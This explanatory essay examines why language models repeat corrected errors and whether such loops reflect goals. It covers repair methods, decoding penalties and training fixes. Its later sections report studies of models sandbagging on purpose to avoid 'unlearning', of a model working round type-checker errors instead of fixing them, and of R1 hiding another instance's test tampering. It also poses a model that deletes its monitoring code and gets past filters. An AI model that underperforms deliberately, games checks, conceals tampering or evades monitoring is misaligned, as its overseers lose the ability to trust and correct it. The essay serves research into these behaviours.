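Restarting the conversation also removes whatever the model got right. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) describes Loci, a method for finding and removing only the mistaken parts of a conversation. Loci keeps a list of the conclusions the assistant has drawn about what the user wants. For example, if the user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m.", the assistant might wrongly record that the flight must leave before 6 p.m. When the user rejects the proposed flight, Loci estimates which conclusion was wrong.

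It gives each conclusion a corruption score, which is the probability that the conclusion rules out what the user really wants. To calculate the score for conclusion i, Loci adds up b(x), the probability that the user wants option x, over all the options that conclusion i excludes:

cᵢ = Σ b(x), summed over the options x that conclusion i excludes.

Suppose the assistant has recorded that the flight must leave before 6 p.m., be direct and cost less than $200. Each of these conclusions has a 0.9 probability of being right. Four flights remain after the rejection. Two break only the time limit, one breaks only the requirement to be direct, and one is neither direct nor under $200. In a simple version of the calculation, each flight's weight is the product of 0.9 for every conclusion it satisfies and 0.1 for every one it breaks. This gives 0.081 for each of the first three flights and 0.009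 for the last. A conclusion's score is the combined weight of the flights that break it, divided by the total weight of all four flights. The scores are 0.64 for the time limit, 0.36 for the direct flight and 0.04 for the price. They can add up to more than 1 because more than one conclusion may be wrong at once.

Loci then takes the conclusion with the highest score. It keeps the conclusion if the score is low, asks the user to verify it if the score is in the middle, and removes it without asking if the score is high. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, for instance, it would ask about the departure time.

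Morosini and colleagues tested Loci mainly on versions of Twenty Questions, in which an assistant identifies a hidden object by asking yes-or-no questions. They counted the extra exchanges the assistant needed after a failure, including questions asked to verify a conclusion. In free conversation, where Llama 3.1 8B wrote the questions and played the user, Loci needed 46 to 79 percent fewer exchanges than the best alternative in each of four subject areas. The table compares Loci with a restart that kept only the fact that the rejected guess was wrong.

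| Task | Extra exchanges after a restart | Extra exchanges with Loci |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty Questions, fixed list of questions | 63.8 | 10.0 |
| Identifying one of 200 bird species | 428.4 | 20.5 |
| Twenty Questions, free conversation | 41.8 | 8.1 |
| Recovering a user's booking requirements | 3.2 | 2.6 |

Restarting took a lot of extra work in the guessing games because the assistant had to gather all its clues again, and it could make new mistakes along the way. In the booking task, a few direct questions recovered the lost information, and restarting was the best alternative to Loci. Loci worked even better in that task when it removed suspect conclusions without verifying them. Whether to repair or restart therefore depends partly on how hard it is to replace the information that a restart discards.

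Asking the model to find its own mistake was less effective. Recovery took longer when Llama ranked its earlier conclusions by how likely they were to need repair than when Loci ranked them. With the same procedure for verifying conclusions, Loci reduced the number of extra exchanges by 41 percent on average.

Loci needs a list of everything the user might want, and it assumes the user's goal stays the same. Those conditions suit a flight search better than open-ended programming. In the running example, the model interpreted the request correctly but was wrong about `load_table`. Loci might handle this if the software recorded assumptions about the function, but Morosini and colleagues did not test such errors.

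### Penalties during decoding

Software can also make repetition less likely as the model writes, without changing the context. A repetition penalty lowers the logit (raw score) of any token that has already appeared, usually by dividing it by a number greater than 1. In *Penalty Decoding*, Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023) applied a repetition penalty to GPT2-XL, an older model, as it continued passages of web text. They measured the share of generated tokens that were repeats and more probable than at their previous occurrence. With a penalty of 1.5, this share fell from 44.1 percent under greedy decoding to 5.4 percent. A common form of sampling reduced it to 17.6 percent without any penalty.

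In a correction, the repetition penalty also lowers the logits of tokens that the model needs. Suppose `skip` has a logit of 3.0 and the correct closing bracket has 2.5. A penalty of 1.5 divides the logit of `skip`, reducing it to 2.0, which would put the bracket ahead if its logit stayed the same. But the earlier code also contains closing brackets, so the bracket's logit falls to 1.67 and `skip` still has the higher logit.

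Strong penalties can also distort the text or end it too early. Zhu and colleagues therefore penalized only tokens that had appeared in the last 100 positions, and made the model less likely to stop too soon. In a chat, a window of 100 tokens might not reach back to the first wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues did not test the method on corrected errors.

Banning the complete failed action is more precise than banning individual tokens, because the model can still use those tokens in other actions. In Gumaan's game experiment, such a ban almost eliminated exact repeats, but the share of illegal moves fell only from 81 to 79 percent because the models mostly replaced one illegal move with another. Removing the text of the failed action isn't always enough either. In the earlier tool-calling experiment, when a description replaced the failed call, the ban still had to block the call about half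 as often as it did with the full record. The model could no longer copy the call but still tended to produce it, which suggests that it was re-deriving it.

### Training models not to repeat

Training can change the tendency itself. In the same paper in which they described self-reinforcement, Xu and colleagues introduced DITTO, a method that trains a model on sentences repeated many times. For each token in copy n, the model minimizes

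loss = −log(1 − |Pₙ − λPₙ₋₁|),

where Pₙ is the token's probability in that copy and Pₙ₋₁ its probability in the copy before. The loss is smallest when Pₙ equals λPₙ₋₁. If λ is 0.5 and a token has a probability of 0.4 in one copy, training pushes it towards 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the one after that.

Xu and colleagues mixed DITTO with ordinary training so that the model could still repeat names and set phrases. DITTO reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting normal text, and it improved the model's summaries of news articles. But its training examples contained whole sentences repeated for no reason. After a correction, the model usually has to repeat most of its earlier code and change one part, and DITTO does not teach it which part is wrong.

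Ordinary post-training may already help. In OLMo 2, most of the shift towards repeating failed moves disappeared during preference training. Gumaan lacked the computing time to test whether reinforcement learning on a game would also remove the effect. He measured it only before such training, using two small Qwen models and the Sokoban prompts from RAGEN, a training framework. Recording an illegal action made both models more likely to repeat it, one by 2.1 nats and the other by 3.8.

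Other researchers have begun to train models specifically for conversations with several turns. *Breaking contextual inertia* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), which Morosini and colleagues cite, uses reinforcement learning to make such conversations more stable.

### What a user can do

When a correction fails, it usually makes more sense to add information than to repeat the objection. Models improved more in the feedback experiments when told what was wrong, and they accepted more corrections when the right answer came with an explanation. Simply telling a model not to repeat a mistake has done little to reduce repetition. In the running example, the user could paste the documentation for `load_table` or say how to remove the empty rows.

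If the error still comes back, a new conversation with a revised prompt is worth trying. The new prompt should include any requirements and facts the user still needs, and what they learned from the failed attempts. Describing the correct method is probably better than listing the wrong ones, since mentioning a wrong answer can make the model more likely to repeat it, but the evidence for this is indirect.

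Users can sometimes keep the earlier part of a conversation. Claude Code lets them return to a point before the failed attempt and restore the conversation, the files or both. Restoring only the conversation would leave faulty edits in the files, as in Jain and Vedam's experiment. Anthropic warns that the feature does not undo changes made through shell commands, so the user may have to reverse those separately.

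Anthropic also advises users to give Claude a test it can run. A test can catch a repeated `skip_blank` before the user sees it, though the model still has to find a correct replacement. If Claude is making new mistakes and getting closer to a solution, restarting may discard useful work.

If the same error appears in a completely new conversation, the model can't have copied it from the old answer unless the user's prompt or a file still contains that answer. The model has probably derived the error again, so restarting again with the same prompt is unlikely to help much. The user will need to supply the correct code or find the answer elsewhere.

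## Why the loop looks like stubbornness, and how a pursued goal would differ

When a colleague says "you're right" about a mistake and then makes it again, we tend to conclude that they didn't mean it or don't want to change. We assume that the person who agreed also controls what they do next.

This assumption is doubtful for a language model, which can write that it agrees with a correction even when it lacks the information it needs to write correct code. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that purely conversational models lack a strong distinction between communicating and acting. When a person's words and actions conflict, we usually go by the actions. If a chat model writes that `skip_blank` doesn't exist and then uses it, the statement and the code are both text, and it isn't obvious which to treat as its real belief. Agents may be easier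 to judge because they can take actions that contradict what they write.

We also know less about what a model might want. Feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses for an animal, but researchers disagree about what drives language models have, if any.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) describes a way of predicting behaviour called the intentional stance. You treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett argues that if this method yields many reliable predictions about something, that thing really does have beliefs and desires. On this view, we can attribute goals to a machine without first finding them inside it. For example, we might say that a chess computer leaves your knight alone because it "knows" that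 taking the knight would lose it a rook.

An attributed desire has to give us predictions we didn't already have. Dennett illustrates this with a lectern. We could suppose that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. It does stay there, but we already knew that it would. "The model wants to keep `skip_blank`" fails the same test if we made up the desire after seeing the argument twice.

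The loop also doesn't fit the more natural explanation, that the model wants working code. A rational agent that wanted working code, and had just agreed that the argument didn't exist, would leave it out. Dennett thinks that when people seem to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. If the same is true of a model in a loop, there may be no answer to whether it meant its apology.

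In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) proposes a stricter rule, the "unity condition". Suppose an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. A simple reflex explains this, so we have no reason to mention what the animal wants. Now suppose another animal responds to many different signs and gets food in many ways. If its movements have nothing in common except that they tend to bring it food, we can say it wants food.

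We can therefore recognize a goal when the means change while the outcome stays the same. An apologize-then-repeat loop usually looks like the opposite, because the model keeps using `skip_blank` even though that doesn't produce what the user asked for. The repetition could still serve a goal other than fulfilling the request.

### What each explanation predicts

Suppose the model's goal is to avoid writing a separate step that removes the empty rows. `skip_blank` serves this goal by making `load_table` appear to do the filtering. The table compares this goal with the other three explanations, treating each as the only cause. Each column is a change an experimenter could make. Deleting or replacing the error also means removing its name from the objection and the apology.

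| Explanation | Delete the error | Replace it with a description | Attribute it to someone else | Resample the reply many times | Block the wrong argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Error becomes less likely | Error becomes less likely | Little change | Mostly the same wrong text | Near-copies or other text, with no common outcome |
| Re-derivation | Error returns | Error returns unless the description supplies the missing fact | Little change | Same error if it is stubborn, otherwise a mixture | New errors based on the same false belief |
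| Inferred role | Errors of all kinds become rarer | Errors stay common, since the description still reports a failure | Errors of all kinds become rarer | Various errors | Other errors, with no common outcome |
| Pursued goal | Error returns if it still serves the goal | Error returns if it still serves the goal | Little change, unless the goal is to be consistent | Same outcome, perhaps by different means | A different means to the same outcome |

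Suppose `skip_blank` appears in 60 percent of second attempts, but in only 10 percent after the experimenter deletes the error. Either copying or an inferred role could explain the drop. To tell them apart, the experimenter could restore the first answer but attribute it to another user. A return to about 60 percent would favour copying, because the text would matter more than who wrote it.

If deleting the earlier answer left the error rate at 60 percent, the model could be deriving the error again or pursuing a goal. Replacing the error with a description or attributing it to someone else wouldn't show which, since neither explanation depends on the earlier answer. An error that survives a clean restart is therefore no evidence that the model is pursuing a goal. Resampling might not help either, because the model could produce `skip_blank` every time in both cases.

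Blocking the argument is more informative. Suppose the harness rejects any code that contains `skip_blank`. A model that was only copying might write `skip_blanks`. A model that falsely believed `load_table` could filter rows might try `omit_empty`, and so might a model whose goal was to avoid the filtering step. To tell these two apart, the harness would have to block every extra argument. The model with the false belief would then have no reason to avoid a separate filtering step and could write one. The model with the goal might still avoid the step in unrelated ways, such as telling the user to clean the file in a spreadsheet or claiming that the file had no empty rows.

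An experimenter could also remove the benefit of the error. If the program already contained a working filtering step, `skip_blank` would save no work, and a model with this goal would have no reason to write it. Copying or a false belief about `load_table` could still lead the model to write it.

So far, there is little evidence that models loop because they are pursuing a goal. In several of the history-editing experiments, models did better after researchers removed an earlier answer, which we wouldn't expect if a goal were causing the loop. When Gumaan's harness banned failed calls and moves, the small models mostly failed in other ways, but he wasn't looking for a hidden outcome that those failures might share.

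### Models that return to the task

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied behaviour that looks more like the pursuit of a goal. They asked models to explain, for example, how to calculate a probability. As each model answered, they used a technique called steering to push its internal activity towards an unrelated concept at every token.

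In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was steered toward the concept of body positions and began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to the mathematics, although the steering was still on. The new explanation was much better but included a stray reference to Snell's law, which is about optics.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama-3.3-70B openly restarted its answer in 7.4 percent of steered trials and improved it in 3.8 percent. Four smaller models improved theirs in less than 1 percent. Without steering, the models never restarted in 7,892 trials.

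This persistence has simpler explanations than a goal, although we might also expect a system with a goal to persist when something disturbs it. McKenzie and colleagues placed the off-topic openings at the start of replies from the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent under steering. The off-topic text was therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model didn't need to detect the steering.

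They then looked at what kept the model on topic after a correction. All the continuations were steered, and a judge scored their relevance. The average score was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Ordinary on-topic text thus accounted for about half of the improvement. The tendency to continue earlier text can keep an error going, but it can also help a model stay on the right subject.

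The researchers don't know what explains the other half. A correction may be a stronger cue than ordinary on-topic text, or it may activate other mechanisms in the network. When the researchers disabled 26 internal features associated with self-correction, the restart rate fell by a quarter. Disabling random features did not reduce recoveries.

Even this behaviour doesn't require a goal in any strong sense. The user's question stays in the context, so a model that writes text to fit the question will tend to return to it. The behaviour meets Bennett's condition somewhat better than a loop does, because the model returned to its task after different distractions. But it did so in fewer than one trial in 25, and the researchers didn't test whether it would find another route if they blocked the usual one.

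After training on examples of self-correction, Llama-3.1-8B restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. The model had learned to announce corrections without getting better at making them, much as a model might learn to apologize without learning to fix the error.

### Consistent errors without a goal

If a model fails in a different way every time, it probably isn't pursuing a goal through its failures. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to separate incoherent behaviour from the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They asked each question many times, usually at least 30, and split the error into two parts:

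error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way, and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

Suppose a model can write the correct code or one of three wrong arguments, `skip_blank`, `omit_empty` and `drop_empty`. Each answer is a list of four numbers, with a 1 in its own position and 0 elsewhere. Under squared error, one of the versions the researchers tried, every wrong answer has an error of 2. If the model always writes `skip_blank`, its variance and error-incoherence are both 0. If it writes each wrong argument a third of the time, bias² is 4/3 and variance is 2/3, so error-incoherence is 1/3.

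Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming and safety questions, though not every model on every task. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, even when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

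However, low error-incoherence is weak evidence of a goal, because a model that copied `skip_blank` every time would score 0. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* similarly objects that a broken model with only one output, or even a rock, is perfectly "coherent" by this definition. The post adds that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks an ability, rather than because it is inclined to do the wrong thing.

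In a reply below the post, one of the researchers agrees that "coherence" was a confusing word and explains that they measured consistency across separate samples. They did not study "in-context error consistency", meaning whether the errors within one transcript are related. A loop is a case of in-context consistency, which can occur without consistency across samples. For example, a model might invent a different argument in each new conversation but stick to it for the rest of that conversation. Copying would produce this pattern, in which errors look incoherent across conversations but stubborn within each one.

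### Testing for a motive

Other researchers change the situation to see what a model's behaviour depends on. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls this work model forensics. The essay defines a harmful action as a mistake if the model didn't realize it was causing harm, and as misalignment if the model knowingly violated the user's intent. One of its examples is a model that deletes the code used to monitor it. Blocking destructive commands with a simple filter, like blocking `skip_blank`, tests which it was. The filter should be enough to stop a confused model, but a model that meant to escape monitoring would get around it.

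The essay also lists ten worrying cases that turned out to have more innocent explanations. *Why did my model do that* investigates one of them. After reading that a score above 50 percent on an arithmetic test would lead to "unlearning" instead of deployment, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3 sometimes gave wrong answers on purpose. R1's reasoning showed confusion about whether the user wanted it to do badly, although the behavior looked like self-preservation. When the researchers made clear that the user didn't want this but left the threat in place, deliberate underperformance fell from 60.5 to 4.2 percent for R1 and from 31.6 percent to zero for o3. If the models had been protecting themselves, they would still have had a reason to underperform.

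A case involving Kimi K2 Thinking gives more evidence of a motive. The model had to add a type checker, which flags certain errors in code, and then commit a file. The existing code was full of these errors, which blocked the commit. In 13 percent of runs, the model used a workaround instead of fixing them. It did this less often as the researchers reduced the number of errors, so its behaviour depended on how much work it could avoid. When they asked about the same situation in the third person, the model never recommended leaving the errors alone.

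The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It was no more likely to choose a narrow review after cheating than after doing the job properly. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence that the model knew it was acting against the developer's wishes. They warn that the model might have suspected a test or misunderstood the choice. *Model Incrimination*, a conference paper on the same case, describes the laziness as a disposition towards less effort.

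So it is not far-fetched that a model would have a goal such as avoiding the filtering step. The Kimi experiment also suggests looking for such a goal in a loop by varying how much work the correct fix takes and checking whether `skip_blank` becomes more common as the work increases.

A simpler possibility to rule out first is that the model lacks or neglects relevant information. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes two tests for this, though it reports no results. One repeats the relevant information just before the model decides, and the other gives the model a way to ask for more. The post attributes a failure to the model's values only if it persists in both tests. For `skip_blank`, the experimenter could put the documentation for `load_table` directly before the second attempt, or let the model look it up. Serval's reminders of the true count worked in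 a similar way.

Real incidents rarely allow such tests. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of possible scheming by AI systems, uses a classifier instructed to assume an ordinary error when uncertain. The same assumption is a sensible starting point for a repeated coding mistake. According to the paper, it is likely to become less plausible for some kinds of behaviour as models improve.

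### Could copying and a goal both be involved?

A model's preference for standing by what it has already written could work through copying. If training had produced such a preference, and the network acted on it through induction heads, evidence of copying would also be evidence of the preference.

R1 showed something like this preference in another experiment from *Why did my model do that*. It read a note from "another instance" of itself, which had secretly made a test easier to prevent the use of models in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 hid the tampering in 46.9 percent of runs, compared with 7.4 percent when the note came from a whistleblowing employee. Several other models showed a much smaller difference.

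Copying alone explains this poorly, because both versions described the same tampering. The researchers attribute the difference to a desire to be consistent. R1 wrote in its reasoning that it had to act consistently with the earlier instance because both were the same model. This is also close to an inferred role, since R1 was working out its own values from what another instance had done. R1 hid the tampering much less often when the note told it to make its own decision.

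If a similar preference caused `skip_blank` to return, attributing the first answer to someone else should make the error less common. The closest evidence is Ni's replay experiment, where authorship made almost no difference for right answers and the result for wrong answers was uncertain.

One could also argue that a mechanism and a goal are two descriptions of the same behaviour. We say that the chess computer is protecting its rook even though it has circuits, so finding an induction head does not by itself show that a model has no goal. Bennett accepts that every action may have a mechanical explanation, but he thinks we have reason to mention a goal when it connects actions that no single mechanism explains. If deleting one earlier line makes `skip_blank` disappear, copying explains it and a goal adds nothing. Dennett seems to agree, writing in a passage Bennett quotes that confirming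 a much too simple mechanical explanation "really does disconfirm the fancy intentional level account".

That conclusion applies only to the case someone has tested. Copying is the most likely explanation for the wrong package paths in the Vico conversation, but it can't explain the first wrong answer in answer thrashing, which came before there was any error to copy. Good behaviour elsewhere isn't conclusive either. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a model with the wrong objectives may still appear helpful, because being helpful can serve those objectives. A capable model with something to hide would also prefer actions it could pass off as mistakes, and a repeated coding error easily passes for one.

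*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) recommends placing a model in realistic simulations and watching how its behaviour changes under different constraints, rather than trying to read a goal from its reasoning. To test a loop this way, researchers could run the same correction many times, block a different route to the outcome each time, and check whether the model's replies still lead there.
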